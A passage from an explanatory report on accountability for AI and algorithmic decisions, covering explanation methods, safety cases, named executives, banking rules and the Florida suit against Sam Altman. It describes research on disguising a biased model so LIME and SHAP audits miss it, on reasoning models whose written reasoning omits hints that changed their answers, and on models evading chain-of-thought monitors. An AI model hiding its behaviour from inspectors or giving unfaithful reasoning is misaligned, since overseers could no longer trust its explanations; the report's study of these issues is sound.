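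A what-if statement is easier to test, an advantage that the court's summary does not mention. An expert can check "You would have passed with two more years at your address" by running the model with the changed data. "Length of residence" alone gives an expert much less to check.

The CJEU also dealt with the usual objection that the details are a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. However, the right concerns the customer's own assessment and does not obviously extend to how the model performed on other people, which the triage patient would need to know.

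### How a biased model passed inspection

LIME and SHAP are two common methods for explaining a complex model's output. Both can work without looking inside the model. They take one person's data, make many altered copies, run these through the model and record how the output changes. If altering income changes the output a lot and altering age hardly changes it, the method reports that income mattered.

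The altered copies often do not resemble real people, and a dishonest company can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a demonstration from three parts. One was a flagrantly biased classifier, which predicted whether a defendant would reoffend from race alone. Another was a harmless classifier that used an invented feature unrelated to race. The last was a detector, which they trained to tell real records from altered copies. The finished model followed a simple rule, where *f* is the biased classifier and *g* the harmless one:

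*model(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and g(x) otherwise.*

Real defendants therefore got the racist prediction, while the explanation method was mostly given the harmless one. The researchers tested this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, on crime data for 1,994 US communities, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, where the hidden bias was based on sex. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test record in both crime datasets and for 91 percent of the loan applicants. In one defendant's explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and the invented feature got a weight of 0.42.

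SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise pushed the sensitive feature out of first place for all the communities, 84 percent of the defendants and 85 percent of the loan applicants. When the harmless classifier used two invented features instead of one, the success rate fell to about 70 percent. The disguised model also matched the original classifier's biased predictions on only 75 to 91 percent of real records, depending on the dataset, while the version built against LIME matched them on all records.

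The experiment is now seven years old, and researchers have kept working on the problem. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, proposes a defence. The experiment also assumes deliberate fraud, which is presumably rarer than carelessness. But it shows that when a forum relies on such tools, a company that controls the model can also control the explanation.

The trick required the model to stay biased on real records, so a table of its decisions by race would have exposed it, and so would reading the code. The equivalent for the triage model is a table of results by age and symptom. An inspector who can choose between a sophisticated explanation of single outputs and a count of outcomes on real data should usually start with the count.

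### When honest explanations disagree

Even an honest lender has to decide what counts as an accurate explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved for a particular input. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

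Two of the measures can give conflicting results even when testers apply both correctly. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a recent default or an unpaid tax bill, and an applicant has both, but the lender names only the default. If a tester keeps the default and removes everything else, the model still refuses, so the explanation looks complete. If a tester removes only the default, the model still refuses because of the tax bill, so the default looks irrelevant.

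Shanklin and colleagues then examine a procedure that a US bank has proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. It compares the applicant with an approved profile and divides the difference in risk score among the factors. When two factors act together, it splits their joint effect between them. In the researchers' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

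Yet correcting either of the paired factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors on the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use were simply wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would change the score isn't a full answer either, because in the example of the default and the tax bill, neither factor would get any weight. The researchers leave this choice open, but they argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short. The bank's illustration used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on each measure.

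Honest companies may respond differently to a demand for a "faithful" explanation, so a forum can require each company to state its method and point of comparison in advance and to apply both to everyone. A company that chooses its method after a complaint can pick the one that gives the most convenient answer.

Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may not give the actual reasons for the output. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of these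 cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

Newer models have replaced both, and the result depends on the task. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written reasoning. That reasoning is worth reading after an incident, since it may point investigators to the cause. But a lender that copied it into a refusal notice would still have to show that it gave the real reasons for the refusal.

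### What makes a record usable after a harm

These cases suggest six tests for any written explanation that somebody may need to rely on later.

The developer should write the explanation before any harm occurs. Once a patient has been injured, the company's staff know which facts would weaken its case, and even honest staff remember their earlier reasoning as better than it was.

A written explanation should be for a particular version of the model. Developers update models often, and a test report on the spring version proves little about the version a hospital was running in the autumn.

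The written explanation should also make claims that could turn out to be false. "The model performs well across patient groups" fits almost any result. The 12 out of 30 in the triage example would contradict a more specific claim, such as "Version 3.2 flags at least 90 percent of urgent patients over 75 who have no fever". A useful claim includes the group, the measure, the pass mark and the size of the test. The size matters because 30 patients are too few to settle much either way.

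Developers should also record known limits, though they have mixed reasons for doing so. A written limit warns the hospital, but it also proves that the company knew. Companies also have a reason to list many vague limits, because they can then blame the hospital for ignoring a warning. Each limit should be specific enough that the hospital knows what to check, as in "We did not test patients without fever separately" rather than "Performance may vary."

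The company has to keep the record long enough for an investigator to use it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to keep redacted passages for five years, as the other two state laws do. The rule does not mention raw test results, which an investigator would need to check the published summary.

Finally, the law should ban false statements in the written explanation. The Illinois act forbids misleading claims about compliance with a framework. It also forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, since developers would otherwise have a strong reason to write as little as possible. Because of this exemption, the central question becomes what the developer knew at the time,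 and the evidence for that is usually in its internal files.

### System cards, technical documentation and safety cases

Technical documentation and safety cases are now alternatives to the system card as the main written record of an AI system. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, a category that explicitly includes emergency triage and credit scoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in given conditions.

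| Test | System card | EU technical documentation | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written before the event | Yes, at release | Yes, before sale or first use | Yes, if the developer has to finish it before release |
| Tied to a version | Names a model, but smaller updates may have no card | Must state the version and how it relates to earlier ones | Covers one system in one setting |
| Claims that could prove false | Test scores, often without a pass mark | Accuracy figures, including for specific groups | Yes, if the authors state them precisely |
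| Known limits | Largely the developer's choice | Required | Appear as assumptions in the argument |
| Retained | Illinois: redacted passages, for five years | Ten years | Depends on the regime |
| Ban on false statements | Yes, in the state laws | Fines for misleading the authorities | Depends on the regime |

A major strength of system cards is that they are public. When they serve as transparency reports, the Illinois act requires large developers to provide the summaries of risk assessments in machine-readable form, so that claims about the model are easier to verify. This will help outsiders compare cards, but a summary without a pass mark is still hard to contradict in any format. Smaller updates need no new report, and in Illinois a large developer's own framework defines which modifications are substantial enough to require one.

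The EU file comes closest to what the triage patient needs. The company would have to record its main design choices and the reasons for them, its test methods, and the system's accuracy for the groups it is meant to be used on. Responsible staff would have to date and sign the test reports. But the 40 percent figure would appear only if somebody had thought to look for it. The patient has no right to read the file, which the company keeps for the authorities, and in most cases the company judges whether the file is good enough. Banks, by contrast, assign the testing of a model's documentation to staff who did not build the model. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep only a shorter file on training and testing, which they must give to the EU's AI Office on request.

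A developer can fill a system card with results without explaining why they justify a release. A safety case starts with a conclusion, such as "this model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. One of those claims might be that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. If someone later gets much better answers with a new prompting technique, that claim has failed, and a reader can see which conclusions depended on it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first kind is the easiest to test, but it weakens as models improve.

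None of the three state laws requires a safety case. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to something close to one. For the most capable models, they must justify why they consider the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The method comes from older industries, and its record there is mixed. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet that left more than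 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that those involved began by assuming the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

The safety case did not prevent the crew's deaths, but it allowed Haddon-Cave to trace the failure. He could compare the file's contents with what the company had told its customer, and his report criticised individuals by name as well as the organisations they worked for.

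## Named owners and personal responsibility

Haddon-Cave could name the people he blamed for the Nimrod fire only after 14 deaths and a long review of the files. A rule that requires a company to name an accountable owner partly settles in advance who is responsible.

Naming an owner saves a regulator from having to work out who was responsible after a failure. It also gives the owner a personal reason to ask awkward questions beforehand, because the owner alone bears the loss of a career or a year's pay, while shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on the company. Whether a rule achieves either purpose depends on what it requires of the named person.

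### Four roles

| Role | What the person has to do | What the authorities must prove to punish the person |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for inquiries | Receive official questions and see that someone answers them | Not applicable, since any penalty falls on the company |
| Signatory | Confirm that a document is accurate | That the document was false and, for criminal penalties, usually that the signatory knew |
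| Executive with a defined duty | Run a stated area with reasonable care | That something went wrong in that area and the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Person liable without proof of fault | Hold a post with the power to prevent a violation | That the violation happened and the person had that power |

In the triage example, a contact would receive the regulator's letter and forward it. A signatory who had certified the published 95 percent figure would be safe, because the figure was true. An executive with a defined duty to manage the model's performance across patient groups would have to explain why nobody had checked how it performed on older patients without fever. If the law allowed liability without proof of fault, and the faulty model broke a safety rule, the chief executive could be guilty without having heard of the problem.

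### Named people in AI rules

The New York and Illinois laws require the weakest role. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a state office, naming a first, second and third point of contact. The New York State Legislature's text makes the first contact responsible for receiving inquiries from the office and other public bodies. It does not require that person to be senior, to know anything about the models or to have any power over them, so a junior lawyer could fill the role. The Illinois General Assembly's text uses almost the same words, and the agency that publishes the list of developers must leave out the contacts' details.

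In both states, the penalties for breaking the safety rules fall on the developer. New York also lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. It is fair to allow that defence, but it means the filing does not establish who inside the company was in charge of the risk.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits, starting in 2028, that assess a company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the safety rules. The word "empowerment" addresses the "nominal responsibility" that Nguyen and colleagues described. An auditor could ask whether the executive in charge of safety has ever delayed a release, controls a budget, or can reach the board without going through the head of product. But the act sets no minimum for that executive's power, and no penalty for a company whose safety executive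 has none, unless the company has also broken its own framework or another duty. The audit rule requires a signature only from the lead auditor, who does not work for the developer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to giving executives defined duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to dividing responsibility for the most serious risks into four jobs: overseeing the work, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the owner, and checking that the arrangement works. The code suggests that a board committee oversee the work, an executive who runs research or product development own the risk, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, support and monitor the owner. This separate executive must not also run the activities that create the risk. Developers must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

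This division makes sense because the head of research can actually stop a training run, while a safety officer in another department may only be able to object. But the head of research also wants the run to succeed, so someone else has to watch. The arrangement is weak because the code is voluntary and the AI Act's fines for these developers fall on the company. If the head of research ignores the risk, the European Commission can pursue the developer, which decides what happens to its executive.

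Some companies have created such a post without a law requiring it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the power to approve training and release decisions, and a duty to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. The officer had real authority on paper but was accountable only within the company.

In China, the rules for naming a responsible person are separate from the rules for punishing individuals. A company that registers a recommendation algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must name a person responsible for algorithm security. Under China's data protection law, people directly responsible for serious violations can be fined up to 1 million yuan and banned from senior posts. In 2022 the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for data violations and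 fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. The regulator chose the company's two top executives, and neither was punished as the named person on an algorithm filing. This suggests that in serious cases, naming someone in advance may matter less than being able to punish whoever was in charge.

### How Britain assigns responsibility in banks

Britain has the most developed system for giving executives defined duties. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that leading bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms. The regime covers a bank that uses AI, but not the company that developed the model.

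A bank has needed approval from the regulators before appointing someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees their treatment of customers. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the person will be in charge of. The bank also keeps a map of how these statements fit together, so that an inspector can spot a risk that nobody is responsible for.

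If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that part of the business. To hold that manager liable, it must also show that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. A manager who took those steps may not be liable even if the outcome was disastrous. The regulator considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they delegated to suitable people and supervised them, and how quickly they responded to warnings.

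Parliament's 2013 act would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, and a 2016 act put the burden of proof on the regulator. The original rule had an advantage, since the manager and the bank hold most of the evidence. But it would also have given every manager a reason to spend working hours building a personal defence file, even though many would never have had anything go wrong in their areas.

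The penalties include unlimited fines, public censure, suspension and a ban from the industry. The bank is not allowed to pay its manager's fine. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The case of Carlos Abarca shows how personal responsibility works after a technical failure. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the platform with help from outside suppliers.

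According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the contract with the supplier, SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before joining TSB. TSB's register of major risks listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would destabilise the bank and harm its customers.

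The migration was due in November 2017, but the programme ran late and Abarca played a key part in postponing the migration. The new plan emphasised testing heavily but soon fell behind too, and the bank departed from some of its testing plans to meet the deadline. A few services had already moved to the new platform, and each launch had run into problems.

On April 5, 2018, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was still waiting for some of the confirmations from outside suppliers on which the letter relied. The confirmations contained caveats and partly described what the suppliers expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. His statement recommending that the migration go ahead covered SABIS's readiness in a single paragraph and said he was satisfied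 that TSB could rely on the letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of April 20 to 22. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and that the bank paid £32.7 million in redress.

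The PRA fined Abarca for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier, SABIS, properly, rather than for the failure of the migration itself. The Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, listed three omissions in its news release: he did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing whether SABIS was capable of doing the job, he did not ensure that TSB obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready, and he did not consider carefully enough whether to investigate further before reassuring the board. He had the authority to do all three. An AI developer's head of safety would be in much the same position if they told the board that a model was ready because a contractor had written to say it was confident.

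The fine was £116,600, cut by 30 percent to £81,620 because Abarca settled. The PRA had already fined the bank £18.9 million, and the FCA fined it £29.75 million, for a total of £48.65 million (Mishcon de Reya, *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018*, 2023). The bank therefore paid about 600 times as much as Abarca. His penalty still mattered, because he had to pay it himself and the notice will remain attached to his name. But the fine came almost exactly five years after the failure, and the PRA did not ban him from the industry.

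The finding against Abarca looks fair, but the penalties alone give too simple an idea of why the migration failed. There are good reasons to hold him responsible, because he was a senior executive responsible for the contract and the risk, and the PRA identified specific things he left undone. The PRA also credited him with the earlier delay and accepted that he believed the bank would not migrate until it was ready. But other executives helped to deliver the programme, another senior manager shared responsibility for outsourcing, and the board oversaw the decision. The law firm Slaughter and May criticised the board in a 2019 review for not asking enough questions, but regulators fined no individual other than Abarca.

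The large fine on the bank reduces this danger. If a regulator could punish only the named owner, the company would have a strong incentive to blame that person and continue the same practices.

### Few penalties and lighter rules

Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. The law firm expected more fines within two years. Far fewer than 47 penalties have followed, and only some were for failing to manage an area of the business. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban and a £1.1 million fine over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Including Abarca's, there have been at least three penalties in well-known cases,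 but Staley's two were for his own actions, which regulators could have pursued without any statement of responsibilities.

The number may be low because managers have become more careful, or because regulators find "reasonable steps" hard to disprove against executives who can afford good lawyers. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the firms were describing themselves to their supervisor.

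Britain is now making the regime lighter. In July 2025 the government consulted on plans to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the response to that consultation, proposes to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own. Banks could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The government would also remove from statute the requirement that firms certify less senior staff and reassess them every year.

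Some changes did not need a new law. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to statements of responsibilities, responsibility maps and the rule that lets a stand-in cover for an absent senior manager for 12 weeks, among others. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) gives April 24, 2026 as the start date for most of them. The remaining changes depend on Parliament, and HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* reports that the government has included them in new financial services legislation.

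The 58 responses to the Treasury partly support the complaint that personal responsibility creates paperwork. Large firms described thousands of annual assessments, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality that added little to the firm's existing records. Many of these respondents would save money under the reform, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. But the complaint is mostly about certificates for large numbers of staff. Respondents who supported cutting the number of senior roles warned that going too far could leave gaps between the remaining owners or overload them. The government says it will keep individual accountability strong, and the duty to take reasonable steps remains.

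An AI law that borrowed from this regime could therefore keep the short list of top owners and drop the annual certificates. The detail in the statements is harder to give up, because if Abarca's had said only that he was "responsible for technology", he could have argued that supervising SABIS was someone else's job.

### When expecting to answer improves judgement

Whether a named owner makes better decisions is partly a psychological question. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on how accountability affects judgement. In a typical experiment, researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their judgements to another person and told others that their answers were confidential. Expecting to justify themselves sometimes made people think harder, sometimes made no difference, and sometimes made their judgement worse.

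Lerner and Tetlock found that people were most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would be answerable to an audience whose views they did not know. They also had to believe that the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was more interested in how they decided than in how things turned out.

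The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed to a position tend to use the extra effort it prompts to defend that position. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants read the evidence in a murder case. Those who did not expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever evidence came first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to explain it avoided this mistake. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not help.

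People who know their audience's views tend to tell it what it wants to hear. Those who expect to be judged by results alone are more likely to keep putting money into a failing project, since stopping would mean admitting the mistake. In some experiments, participants who were held accountable also gave more weight to irrelevant details because they were trying to use everything they had been told.

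Britain's rule fits these findings fairly well. Senior managers know their duties from the first day, the regulators are informed, and "reasonable steps" is a test of how the manager worked. But regulators also publish what they like to see, so a manager can learn to produce the expected minutes and sign-offs, which is the conformity the experiments would predict. A regulator can counter this by asking about substance, as the PRA did when it examined the contents of SABIS's letter instead of just noting that the letter existed.

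The evidence has limits. Many participants were students who had little at stake and had to justify an answer to a researcher a few minutes later. An executive whose bonus depends on a product launch faces much stronger pressure, and for much longer.

### Signing the accounts

The United States relies more on signed certifications. After accounting frauds destroyed Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An executive who knowingly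 certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful.

The signature makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance, but a prosecutor still has to prove that the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. An Alabama judge later held him liable for almost $2.9 billion in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower.

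Studies of the effect have reached different results. In the summer of 2002, US regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, and researchers studied how share prices reacted. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no sign that investors learned anything from the statements. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' shares rose when their chiefs certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to read, so a personal guarantee may be more useful there. If so, one might also be useful from AI developers, whose internal tests are even harder for outsiders to see.

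Share prices reflect only what investors believed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, examined companies' accounts. Companies had increasingly bent accounting estimates to improve their profits. After the act, they did this less but manipulated their operations more, for example by cutting research or offering discounts late in the year to reach a profit target. Accounts that result from this second kind of manipulation are still accurate, so an executive can honestly sign them. The act also changed the rules for auditors, so neither change can be attributed to certification alone.

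Certification works as well as it does because accounting has detailed standards and an outside auditor checks the figures. A certificate that a model's risks are "acceptable" would have much less force, since a prosecutor could hardly prove it false. It would be more useful for an executive to certify facts, such as that the company ran every test in its framework on the version it released and gave the board all the results. In OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, such a signed statement would have shown whether the company had assessed loss of control.

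### Liability without proof of fault

US food and drug law does not require proof that an executive knew of a violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 federal inspectors told him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. They found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and again in March 1972, though conditions had improved by then. Park had asked his staff about Baltimore, and they told him the manager there was dealing with it. He testified that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive.

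A jury convicted Park, who was fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). The government had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. It did not have to show that he intended the violation or took part in it. Park could have avoided conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

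The doctrine protects an owner without authority, because someone who could not have acted is not guilty. It also makes defensive paperwork less valuable, since a file of memos does little to help an executive if the problem remains. But a conscientious executive cannot be sure how much effort will be enough, and may be convicted for trusting a competent subordinate.

Later penalties have been heavier. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under this doctrine to the company's misleading marketing and paid $34.5 million between them. After eggs from an Iowa company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, its owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter each received three months in prison. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. According to its lead opinion,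 the two men were being punished for their own failure to prevent the problem, not for what their employees did.

Prosecutors have used the doctrine so rarely that its effect on other executives is hard to measure. It also requires a clear violation. An inspector can see rats in a warehouse, for example, and the law forbids storing food there. No comparable rule yet specifies how reliable a frontier developer's safeguards must be. Without one, a court could hold the chief executive responsible only for breaches of publication duties or of the company's own framework, and the company could protect the executive by keeping that framework vague.

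### Florida's case against Sam Altman

In June 2026 Florida sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, although no law had assigned him a duty for AI safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which also names five OpenAI entities, alleges that the defendants misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and reliability and sold a product that endangered users, including children. Most of the claims rest on the state's general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state need not prove that Altman knew.

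The state does have to connect Altman to the conduct. The complaint alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, chose which features it included, and approved the harmful behaviour. Except for those about the defendants' public statements, the state makes its allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but has not witnessed the events. Its account of Altman's management draws on a magazine investigation, and it cites former employees on the company's priorities.

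When Britain's regulators began the Abarca case, they already had a document listing his responsibilities. Florida has to establish Altman's in court, where he can reply that hundreds of people worked on the product. Suing him as chief executive also does little to show who decided, for example, how to test the model's conversations with teenagers. A statement of responsibilities might have shown whether that was Altman or someone else.

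In the first four months of the case, the parties mostly argued about which court should hear it. Breckenridge (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, that the state wanted the case returned to state court. A federal judge agreed and sent it back in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

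On September 28 the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The injunction would stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*). Uthmeier had also widened an earlier investigation of the company to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The motion is the latest reported step, and the question of Altman's personal liability remains open.

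## Independent validation inside the firm: the example of banks

An accountable owner usually learns about a model from the people who built it, much as Carlos Abarca relied on the letter from TSB's supplier. Large banks try to avoid this problem by having a separate group of employees test their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter known as SR 11-7, gave this practice its standard form in the United States. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies replaced the letter in April 2026, but much of the practice remains.

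SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Banks use such models to grant loans, value investments and calculate how much capital they need. A bank can lose money because a model is wrong, or because somebody uses a sound model for a purpose it does not suit.

### One credit model's path through a bank

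Suppose a large US bank builds a model to forecast whether a personal loan applicant will default within a year. The bank is invented, but its procedures follow the 2011 letter and common practice.

The developers first enter the model in the inventory, the bank's list of models in use, under development or recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose, version, data, users and last validation date. Without this list, validators would test only the models somebody remembered to send them, and an examiner could not tell which models the validators had missed.

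The bank then assigns the model a risk tier. The bank will use it to decide on about $600 million of lending a year, so it goes into the top tier and gets the most thorough testing. A model that forecasts demand for printed brochures might get only a brief yearly check.

The head of personal lending becomes the owner, because that business uses the model and can stop using it. The developers write the documentation. SR 11-7 called for enough detail that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions. The validators are the first such readers, and they can send the documentation back if they cannot follow it.

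Validation has three parts. Validators assess conceptual soundness by asking whether the model's design suits its purpose. At this stage they notice that the developers trained the model only on people who applied in a branch, while the bank also plans to lend to customers of an online broker. Ongoing monitoring after the launch shows whether applicants still resemble the training data and whether staff use the model as intended. Outcomes analysis compares the forecasts with what borrowers did.

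Nobody can yet say how well the model will work for the broker's customers. The validators therefore approve it with a limit of 4,000 broker loans in the first year. The bank has also set a threshold in advance: the validators must issue a finding if defaults in any group exceed the forecast by more than 20 percent. The rule applies only to groups with at least 100 forecast defaults, because chance alone can produce large percentage errors in small groups. After a year, the results are as follows:

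| Source of application | Loans | Forecast default rate | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch, existing customers | 24,000 | 2.0% | 480 | 468 | 0.98 |
| Branch, new customers | 12,000 | 3.5% | 420 | 437 | 1.04 |
| Online broker | 4,000 | 4.0% | 160 | 232 | 1.45 |
| All loans | 40,000 | 2.65% | 1,060 | 1,137 | 1.07 |

Defaults across all loans were only 7 percent above the forecast, but among the broker's customers they were 45 percent above it. If the model were right about those customers and each defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(4,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 12 defaults. They had 72 more defaults than forecast, nearly six times that. Borrowers don't default independently, since a recession hits many of them at once, but a recession should have raised defaults among branch customers too.

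The 72 extra defaults cost the bank about $650,000, at an average loss of $9,000 each. Without the limit on broker loans, the total could have been several times larger.

The validators describe the fault in a finding, rate its severity and set a deadline for the owner to fix it. Until the developers retrain the model, the bank will multiply its forecasts for the broker's customers by 1.45. The head of personal lending objects because the bank will then turn away many applicants whom the broker has already sent. The dispute goes to a committee under the chief risk officer, and the board's risk committee will hear of it if the owner misses the deadline. Internal auditors check that this process works, but they do not repeat the validation.

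The bank's supervisor can then pick the model from the inventory, ask for its file and check whether anyone acted on the finding. If examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank correct it.

### How colleagues can challenge each other

In its 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve described "effective challenge" as critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can identify its limits and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence.

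In the example, validators whose bonuses rose with lending would have had a reason to accept the 7 percent average without investigating further. The validators also needed enough skill to think of examining the broker's customers separately. Their discovery would have achieved nothing if the head of personal lending could have ignored it.

SR 11-7 allowed banks to validate models with their own staff. Validators were generally supposed to be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could run some of the tests, since they know the model best, as long as an independent person critically reviewed their work and did further testing.

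A bank can support this separation by having validators report to the chief risk officer instead of the head of lending, basing their pay on the quality of their reviews, and giving them written authority to take disputes to more senior managers. But the guidance attached to the 2011 letter advised judging independence by actions and outcomes, because a separate reporting line is little proof of it. An examiner should be suspicious of a validation team that has passed every model for five years without a serious finding, whoever the team reports to.

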